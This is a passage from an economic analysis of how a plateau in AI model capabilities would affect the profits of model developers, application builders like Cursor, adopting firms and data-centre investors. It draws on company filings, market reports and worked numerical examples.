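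| Situation | Developer's profit from supplying the builder | Developer's profit from selling the product itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees stay at $40 | $17.60 | $37.60 |
| Fees fall to cost, product still sells for $100 | $0 | $37.60 |
| Fees fall to cost, product price falls equally | $0 | $20 |

The developer now makes nearly half as much by supplying the builder as by selling the product, and as a supplier it doesn't have to win over law firms one by one. If a plateau let rivals catch up and push fees down to cost, all the profit would come from the finished product.

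But the developer would also lose its cost advantage. Today, if both charged $82.40 for the product, the developer would make $20 and a builder would make $2.40. If token fees fell to the developer's cost, the builder would pay no more for tokens than the developer does. Builders would therefore face more competition from their suppliers, but on more equal terms. Fees probably wouldn't fall that far, so developers would keep some of the advantage.

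Anthropic's recent growth suggests how much a developer depends on having better models than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue growth at 45%. He considers this disappointing and connects it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. He also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If models stopped improving, that plan would fail, and Anthropic would need other reasons for customers to stay.

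### Cursor and Claude Code

The best-documented contest between a builder and its supplier is in coding. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, came out in March 2023 and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. In a Business Insider profile, *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, Goel and Rollet (2026) quote an employee's estimate that Cursor once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Before Anthropic released Claude Code, its own coding tool, its executives privately told Cursor's leaders that Claude Code was more of a research effort than a major commercial push.

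| Date | Cursor's revenue at an annual rate | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $100 million | Anthropic releases Claude Code in February |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | About $2 billion | Claude Code reaches $2.5 billion |
| June 2026 | $4 billion | SpaceX agrees to buy Cursor |

A better model was part of the reason Claude Code overtook Cursor. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, argues that Opus 4.5 moved coding from editors, where AI helps a programmer, to agents that do a whole job. An editor matters less when people write less of the code themselves. On 5 January Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, called what one employee described as an "emergency" meeting and told staff that the company had to build its own model.

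Price also mattered. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites one estimate that someone who uses a $200 monthly plan to its limit could consume about $5,000 of computing power. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models, but if the $5,000 is at list prices and Anthropic's costs are 56% of those, such a user would still cost it $2,800, or 14 times the subscription. Cursor also subsidised individual users, but less heavily.

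Cursor was losing money even before paying for staff and research. Its gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter to January 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. By April the margin was slightly positive. Sacra credits cheaper models, including Composer, which Cursor fine-tunes from open-weight models. Sacra also reports that Cursor made money on large corporate accounts but still lost money on individual developers.

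A company that builds its product on one developer's model also risks losing access to that model. Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a rival coding product, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI. A plateau would reduce this risk, because the company could switch to an equally good model from another developer.

Cursor didn't have enough chips to train a top model alone. In April it made a deal with SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February and owned very large computing clusters. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, paying in shares at an implied value of $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). That price was about 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue in June. Nordqvist's multiple of 23 is based on revenue of $2.6 billion, which covers only sales to businesses.

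SpaceX already had a motive to buy Cursor that a plateau would give every developer. An xAI contractor told Goel and Rollet that the Grok model was not the "best at coding", so SpaceX couldn't expect to win programmers with the model alone. Cursor gave it business customers and a large record of how people write and correct code. Cursor lost its independence, but its shareholders did very well. A developer that wants to sell applications may have to pay a builder's owners a great deal to get started, at least where the builder has customers or data that the developer can't easily get itself.

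Buying Cursor added only a little to SpaceX's revenue at first. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, helped by leases of computing power as well as Cursor. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed about $500 million in the seven weeks that SpaceX owned it, or roughly a tenth of the increase.

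### Who earns the margin

Anthropic earned far more than Cursor in 2026. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and about $17 billion in the third quarter. Available estimates also put the gross margins of the two leading developers above Cursor's.

| Company | Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Quarter to January 2026 | −23% |
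| Cursor | April 2026 | Slightly positive |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 33% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | About 44% |

The 2025 figures come from a newsletter, Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility*, and none of the numbers is an audited gross margin. Accounting choices also affect them. The Information reports that some startups classify part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises their gross margin without reducing their losses. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's way of recording revenue makes its headline figures look larger than some competitors'.

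Anthropic's filing doesn't settle whether model developers would keep the value. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. This ratio can't be converted into a gross margin because the spending covers more than serving customers.

Cursor is also a poor guide to application builders in general. Model developers compete hardest in coding, and coding agents use a lot of tokens. A builder whose product needs only a few model calls per customer could have a much higher margin with the same suppliers.

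### How easily others can copy an application

Cursor began as an improved version of VS Code, an editor whose code Microsoft had published. Its customers now have similar options. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an IT consulting firm that had paid about $200,000 for 800 licences received a renewal offer of roughly $1.5 million for the same usage. The firm bargained the price down to $250,000. Sanofi, a drug company, faced a fivefold price increase, and its chief digital officer said he might not renew because he got a better deal with Claude Code. Other companies replaced both Cursor and Claude Code with open-source scaffolds, cutting their coding bills by as much as 97%.

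Cursor asked the consulting firm for a 650% price increase. The firm kept Cursor, but having alternatives helped it hold the increase to 25%. Copies of a product can therefore shift value from its builder to its customers, even if no customer leaves.

If models stopped improving for a while, customers would have more reason to build their own tools. Suppose a law firm pays $40,000 a month for a contract reviewer. With AI writing most of the code, the firm could build its own for $200,000 and run it for $10,000 a month. If new models forced the firm to rebuild every four months, its tool would cost an average of $60,000 a month, and buying would be cheaper. If one version lasted eighteen months, the average would fall to about $21,000 a month.

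Copies last longer in a plateau, but continued progress could also make copying worthwhile, because better coding agents would make copies cheaper to rebuild. In this example, the firm would save money even if it rebuilt its copy every four months, as long as each rebuild cost less than $120,000.

Bersin found that only about 8% of more than 200 companies were building real business applications with AI. He also says his own product took almost four years of work, including adding workflows and training it for the field. This counts against Monasterio's claim that a frontier model could rebuild some startups' products from a single prompt, today or within six months, though he is describing the weakest startups. A law firm can easily copy a product's screens and instructions, but it still needs test contracts, staff to maintain the software and someone to take responsibility when it misses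 a clause.

New competitors may be a bigger problem for builders than customers who write their own software. The venture capital firm Madrona argues in *While Big AI Burns Cash, Here's Where Founders Win* that the difficulty of engineering used to limit each specialised market to two or three serious competitors, but no longer does. Madrona presents this as an opportunity for founders, but it also makes it easier for others to compete with them.

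### Established software companies

A company that already keeps a customer's records can add an AI feature to the software that holds them. It has a contract with the customer, has usually passed the customer's security checks, and can show the feature to people who use its software every day. A startup has to ask for access to the same records, and the company that holds them may refuse. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace chat service Slack, changed Slack's terms to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk for their own AI search products.

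A plateau would help established companies that are slow to adopt AI. When models improve quickly, a startup can rebuild its product around a new ability before a large company has finished planning. Eighteen months without new abilities would give the large company time to catch up. Cheaper models would also help. Bersin reports that Microsoft is designing its own models to cost a tenth as much as frontier models.

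But large suppliers appeal to buyers partly because models are changing quickly. Tunguz argues that when models change every 42 days, buyers can't put together a set of the best specialised tools, so they look for a platform they can trust for three to five years. If he is right, a plateau would make specialised tools easier to choose and combine. Builders are adapting to the current demand for broad platforms. Harvey, which began by selling to law firms, now also sells to other professional services firms and has built a tax model with the accounting firm PwC.

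Distribution didn't protect Microsoft from Cursor, even though Cursor was built from Microsoft's own editor. Programmers could switch easily because their code sits in ordinary files that any editor can open. Personnel records and sales histories are usually harder to move, so the established companies that hold them are probably better protected. But the fall in Thomson Reuters' shares suggests investors don't think a large collection of private data makes an established company safe.

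### What protects an application

Private data is probably the protection that a plateau would strengthen most. If a builder has years of lawyers' corrections, a rival without them can't catch up by switching to a better model, because there won't be one. But many of these records belong to customers, who may not let the builder train on them. Madrona argues that models learn from public material, so they lack the data inside an industry's daily work. That is less true once a model developer sells its own agents to the industry, because their use can generate similar data if customers agree to share it.

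Integrating with a customer's systems takes time, and a plateau wouldn't shorten the work much. Madrona gives the example of a startup that spends two years learning how a construction company handles changes to its orders. If models keep improving, agents may learn to operate such systems with little custom software, making those two years of work less valuable. A plateau would limit that loss to what current agents can cause.

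Regulatory approval becomes more valuable when models stop improving. Suppose a medical product needs a year to win approval. On METR's trend since 2023, the best models' time horizon would grow about sevenfold in that year, so the product could look badly out of date at launch. During a plateau, it would still be current. A competitor that applied on the first day of an eighteen-month plateau would win approval with six months left, so the advantage would mostly go to companies that applied early.

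Some model developers could also accept liability for mistakes. Madrona claims that general-purpose developers won't take legal and financial responsibility for results in particular industries, but a developer that needed finished products to earn a profit might become more willing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to cover losses, and its promise to do so would be worth more than a startup's.

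A plateau would make the risk of mistakes easier for a builder or its insurer to price, though it wouldn't change who is legally responsible. Suppose a builder reviews 1,000 contracts a month and makes a costly mistake in one out of every 1,000. If it changes models every four months, it sees about four such mistakes with each model, and chance typically moves that count up or down by half. Over eighteen months with the same model, it would see about 18, and chance would typically move the count by only about a quarter, giving a more reliable mistake rate on which to base the price.

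Trust comes partly from the same record of consistent results. Monasterio says it also comes from security and from tests that reflect how an industry works. These take time to establish whether or not models plateau, and a company that customers have relied on for twenty years starts ahead of a new builder.

### If models keep improving

Jasper and Adept show two ways a better-funded developer can hurt a builder. Adept's computer-operating model lost out to general-purpose ones, and in June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team, and licensed its technology. A plateau in 2022 might have saved Adept's business if its own model had become good enough to sell.

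Jasper, a copywriting company, raised money at a $1.5 billion valuation in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. ChatGPT's model was only a modest improvement on those Jasper already used, but OpenAI was now selling directly to people who wanted help with writing. Even if models stop improving, companies that build on them can still face competition from a supplier that turns an existing model into a product.

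General tools may be easier for a platform to absorb than specialised applications. Jeff McMillan, who runs McMillanAI, points out in TechRadar's *Bad news* that cloud companies built their own monitoring and management tools and squeezed out the startups that sold them. Thousands of companies selling applications on top of the cloud survived. If the comparison holds, a builder that sells general tools for routing requests between models or checking their output is more exposed than one that sells contract review.

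The comparison with cloud companies is weaker for applications, because a model can do much of the work of reviewing a contract, which the computers those companies rented out couldn't do. McMillan also warns that an industry's success is a poor guide to how any one company will do. Of about 50,000 American internet startups founded between 1998 and 2002, he counts fewer than ten lasting giants.

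Builders can still do very well when models keep improving. Harvey and Legora rebuilt their contract review around abilities that Anthropic had paid to develop. Cursor's revenue grew about 20-fold between the start of 2025 and February 2026, while models were improving rapidly, though by then Cursor earned only about 44% of the combined revenue of Cursor and Claude Code. If models had stopped improving at the start of 2025, Cursor might have kept a larger share of its market, but that market would probably have been much smaller.

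## What a plateau would do to return on investment

A plateau could give application builders longer to recover their costs but still be bad for other investors. A firm adopting AI would have time to reorganise around a model before it became outdated, but would also be stuck with that model's faults. A model developer might lose more revenue to price cuts than it saved on training. The owner of a data centre built for growing demand would need that demand to grow without better models to create new uses.

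### The incentive to wait

Buying a new technology can be a mistake, even if it is profitable, when a much better version is on its way. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in 1976, in an essay reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He thought economists had neglected expectations when they studied how quickly firms adopt new technology. A firm that seems irrationally slow may expect the technology to improve, so faster innovation can delay adoption. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) found empirical support for the argument, though long before foundation models existed.

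A firm has little reason to wait before buying access to an AI model, because it can pay by the month or by the token and switch later. The expensive part is reorganising work around the model. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million retraining staff and changing its procedures to suit the current model, and then saves $60,000 a month. A better model would save $100,000 a month, but the firm would have to spend another $1 million to reorganise. The table gives the firm's total gain over three years, ignoring interest.

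| What the law firm does | Better model arrives in 6 months | Better model arrives in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganises now and keeps the current model | $1.16 million | $1.16 million |
| Reorganises now and again for the better model | $1.36 million | $0.88 million |
| Waits for the better model | $2.00 million | $0.80 million |

The firm should start reorganising now if the better model is eighteen months away, but wait if it is six months away, even though reorganising now would be profitable.

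This works only if the firm expects the plateau. A firm that isn't sure whether the better model will take six months or eighteen can wait six months and, if nothing has arrived, reorganise then and still gain $0.80 million. With these numbers, starting now is better only if the firm thinks the longer wait is at least 64% likely. An unexpected plateau would do little to speed up adoption until it was well under way.

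In this example, a plateau makes starting now the firm's best choice, but the firm earns $840,000 less than it could if the better model came in six months. The firm would gain from a plateau mainly if it would otherwise keep putting off the decision because another improvement always seemed close.

A firm has less reason to wait when its first reorganisation makes the next one cheaper. If the law firm could adapt to the better model for less than $360,000, it should start now, even with that model six months away. Cleaner records and lawyers' training in checking a model's work would probably remain useful after the switch, but skills specific to one model might not. *Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic theory, describes economic models in which such skills discourage firms from switching.

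Large companies don't seem to be waiting for better models. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Smaller firms may be waiting, but they may equally lack the staff or the money.

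### What adopting firms have gained so far

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of returns, covering almost 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The paper came out in February, so the answers predate most of this year's growth in agents.

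Company accounts also show little benefit from AI outside the largest technology companies. In October Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared seven large technology companies with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Apollo analysis shows no one besides the biggest tech giants is seeing any benefit* that revenue per worker at the seven rose from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 this year. At the other companies it has stayed near $550,000 since 2019. Profit margins at those companies were also roughly flat, and Slok saw no sign that AI had raised their productivity.

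This comparison would miss a modest gain. If AI had already delivered the full 1.4% that executives expect, revenue per worker at the 493 companies would be only about $7,700 higher, which is hard to see on a chart that also reflects prices, wages and the business cycle. Margins also change for reasons other than AI. Slok (2026) observed in an earlier note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, that health care margins have halved since 2015, and for most of that time companies did not have generative AI. The seven technology companies are a poor guide to what AI does for its users, because several of them sell chips, computing power or AI itself.

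The AI100 panel reached a similar conclusion. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns and wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". This is twelve experts' judgement of the evidence, so it shouldn't count as another measurement.

Economists disagree about whether AI's effect is visible yet in national productivity figures. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford saw a productivity take-off in the latest American jobs report. His view fits a J-curve, in which firms first bear the cost of reorganising and benefit only later. Federal Reserve staff are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes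 that predate generative AI, and think AI's effect on it has been small so far. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. An average across all firms is therefore a poor guide to what heavy users gain.

Studies of particular jobs find larger effects, in both directions. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so the effects are probably a different size now. The programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with surveys that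 ask people how much AI helps them.

Time saved on a task may also never show up in a firm's accounts. If a lawyer finishes a review an hour early, the firm gains only if the lawyer does other useful work, the client pays for the result rather than the hours, or the firm eventually needs fewer lawyers. McKinsey's respondents were still trying to capture more of the benefit from individual workers' use of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data, although employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from 2024. Some savings come from avoided purchases, and 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build its own.

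The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* adds that returns take time to show up in an income statement and that companies often measure them incompletely. The evidence rules out a large average gain by early 2026, but not good returns at firms that use AI heavily or small gains at many others.

### Weak models or slow adaptation

A plateau would keep returns low if they are low because models aren't good enough. But if the cause is that firms haven't adapted yet, a plateau would give them time to do so.

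Arvind Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, divides AI's spread through the economy into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early adopters learn to use the products, and organisations change how they work. A plateau would stop only the first stage. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software engineering.

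His main example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. The large gains came after about 40 years, when factories rearranged the whole floor around the assembly line, which they could do because electric power can go wherever a machine needs it. Eighteen months is a small part of such a process. A plateau would let a firm finish a few projects with a stable tool, but not discover the equivalent of the assembly line.

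Narayanan also explains why faster coding hasn't made software teams several times more productive. He divides their work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Building was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and changed nothing else, the job would still take two-thirds as long, so a team could work at most 1.5 times as fast. A model that is better only at building can't raise that limit. To exceed it, the firm would have to change the other two-thirds of the work, or models would have to become good enough to do it.

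Fortune (2026) reported in July that Slok likewise blames slow returns outside the technology industry on regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes. None of these depends much on how capable the model is.

But the models are part of the problem too. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading developers released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, detects its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. Narayanan suggests that firms having little success with AI may know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't. It is also hard to blame slow adaptation alone in OpenAI's case. Few organisations have adapted more, yet its agents still fail at much of its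 research work when unaided.

The earlier three-hour example shows roughly how much each cause matters. With a 46% success rate and half an hour of checking, the agent saves 53 minutes on average.

| Change | Average time saved per task |
|---|---|
| None | 53 minutes |
| The firm halves the time spent checking | 68 minutes |
| A better model succeeds 60% of the time | 78 minutes |
| The firm gives the agent only tasks it does 79% of the time | 112 minutes |

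The 79% is the rate at which OpenAI's agents succeeded at monitoring training runs, and it may not apply to three-hour tasks. Still, the last row suggests that a firm can gain more by learning which work to give the agent than by waiting for a somewhat better model. But the agent then does fewer tasks, so a firm with little suitable work would soon run out of gains, and after that only a better model would help.

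A plateau would therefore help most where mistakes are easy to catch and the firm has plenty of suitable work, and least where an undetected mistake is costly. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or used where the stakes are high, but not all three at once. Eighteen months of better procedures wouldn't remove that limit, but they might let a firm work around it by adding human checks or using a narrower tool.

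A plateau could lead some organisations to adapt less. EDUCAUSE's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), by a technology executive at Emerson College, suggested that if language models were near their limits and adoption stayed slow, higher education wouldn't need to reinvent itself completely. It recommended teaching people to use AI, improving the college's data and adopting tools selectively. The plateau it considered didn't arrive, but most of its advice would have helped anyway, because trained staff and well-organised data are useful with any model.

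### Developers: cheaper training and cheaper tokens

A developer's profit depends on how much it earns from each unit of use and how much it spends on the next model:

profit = (p − c)q − R − F

Here p is the price of a unit of use, c is the cost of serving it, and q is the number of units sold. R is spending on new models, and F is spending on everything else. In a plateau, a developer might cut R, but rivals would catch up and competition would push p towards c.

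Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its operating loss was $567 million, compared with an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't mean that it sells its models below cost. It also bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

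Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to 吕 (2026), *Anthropic更新招股书*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. That total covers both serving customers and developing models. The table shows how the quarter's operating result would change if 40% of the total went on development, a plateau let Anthropic halve that spending, and other costs stayed the same.

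| Assumption | Quarterly operating result |
|---|---|
| As reported | −$0.6 billion |
| Development computing halved | +$1.4 billion |
| Also, prices fall 12% | −$0.6 billion |
| Also, prices fall 41% instead | −$5.5 billion |
| Prices fall 41% and use doubles | −$1.5 billion |
| Prices and serving costs per unit fall 41%, and use doubles | +$3.4 billion |

A 12% price cut would cancel the whole saving. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. At that pace, prices would be 12% lower in less than a year. They could fall faster in a plateau, as they did after GPT-4. The 41% in the table is Ramp's figure for this year's fall in average token prices.

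The last row depends on serving costs falling as fast as prices. This is plausible, because researchers could work on making a fixed model cheaper to run, and newer chips would help. But every developer would be doing the same, so the savings might go to customers.

Whether a developer could cut its development spending depends on why models had stopped improving. If larger training runs no longer helped, it could stop paying for them. If progress depended on a new data centre, it would still have to pay for one. If each improvement had become harder to find, it might spend more, for fear that a rival would find the next one first. If Anthropic's business depends on using AI to improve AI, as Mowshowitz believes, it could hardly cut research. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, however, Forrester expects pressure to cut it, because public shareholders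 may prefer profits now to new models later.

At the end of September, Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027, a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

The first year's payments for computing will slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue if revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its present rate. Reaching that would take less than nine months at the third quarter's growth of 47%, but almost three years at 10% a quarter. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that revenue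 may not keep growing at comparable rates, or at all.

Even so, eighteen months without better models probably wouldn't leave Anthropic unable to pay its bills. If payments are spread evenly within each period, about $128 billion falls due in the eighteen months from October 2026. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the start, and its customers would keep paying it. Its share listing on 19 November has since raised more, $81.3 billion according to Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to Anthropic rather than to existing shareholders. Under its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, the company itself was to sell 97% of the shares on offer.

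吕 reports that about $214 billion of the commitments also carry conditions or a right to terminate before they take effect. The conditions include partners obtaining finance, buildings being ready and regulators giving approval. Anthropic could therefore pay less than the full amount, but it can't cancel the $214 billion just because demand disappoints.

Anthropic's shareholders have less protection from a plateau than the company does. In early November some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue tripled to $200 billion and Anthropic kept its adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, it would make $30 billion a year. The valuation would still be 50 times that profit. A buyer at that price is counting on revenue much more than tripling, or on much higher margins.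 A plateau that slowed growth and cut prices could lose that buyer a lot of money even if Anthropic paid all its bills.

### Data centres built for growing demand

Owners of chips and data centres spend most of their money before the new capacity has any customers. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom in data-centre investment partly to expected future demand. If that demand is for things only better models could do, a plateau would leave some of the capacity idle or cheap.

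Demand is currently ahead of construction. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. They calculate that revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years. This implies that yearly costs will rise to about 3.8 times their present level. The table shows the share of those costs that revenue would cover after two years of slower growth.

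| Yearly revenue growth | Share of yearly cost covered after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 64% | 100% |

Owners could reduce the damage by building less. Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still cut chip orders that haven't been delivered. If they cancelled half of the planned additions, revenue would need to grow only 30% a year. Chipmakers would then bear much of the loss.

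Wider use of existing models could supply a lot of revenue growth, because so many firms use AI lightly or not at all. If the number of heavy users doubled in two years while prices fell 40% a year, each heavy user would have to buy about 3.7 times as much as now, measured at today's prices, for revenue to grow 64% a year. On OpenRouter, an agent's request brings in about seven times as much revenue as a person's. At that ratio, a firm whose staff now make all its requests would reach 3.7 times its current spending by handing nearly half of them to agents.

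That is a big change for one firm to make in two years, but it wouldn't need a better model if today's agents can do the work. The result depends heavily on price. If prices held steady, each heavy user would have to buy only about a third more. Data-centre owners therefore have more to fear from a plateau that starts a price war than from one that only stops new uses from appearing. Slok's October note gives reason to worry about both, since he thinks most large companies don't need the latest model and now see tokens as a cost to control.

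The cause of the plateau matters at least as much. If models stopped improving because chips or electricity were scarce, the owners of working data centres could charge more, as suppliers of short-term computing power seem to be doing already, but anyone still waiting to build would be worse off. If the cause was instead that more computing power no longer helped, developers would have less reason to rent chips for training. Existing owners would then lose some demand from their largest customers just as new data centres opened, and those still waiting to build would be worse off too.

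Debt would spread the losses. Huxiu estimates that companies have issued more than $680 billion of AI-related bonds, and that capital spending by four of the largest technology companies has reached 2.44% of American GDP. Apollo warns that if the payoff comes slowly, the companies that build the largest data centres would have to borrow more and could lose their credit ratings, and that the damage could push the economy into recession. Some of Anthropic's partners depend on outside finance to build the capacity it has ordered. If a plateau made lenders reluctant to lend, those projects could shrink or be delayed, and the resulting shortage of computing power would help to prolong the plateau.

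In Warren and Gildea's history of about 200 technology booms that required a physical build-out, three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. In most of the busts, companies had built more than their paying customers could support. AI companies as a whole haven't yet done this, but they could if they fall short of the 64% growth requirement.

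Continued progress wouldn't necessarily protect these investors. Huxiu reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks this autumn, while Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the capabilities index. Shares can fall because investors paid too much, borrowing costs rise or customers take longer to adapt than expected.

Huxiu's study of 914 AI companies also found that when investors lost faith in one kind of AI, they usually moved their money to another. Funding for companies that automate office work once fell 86% in two years, but total private investment in AI never fell by half for long. If that pattern holds, a plateau in foundation models could send new money to application builders. Data centre owners can't move the money they have already spent, so their best hope would be that those builders need a great deal of computing power.
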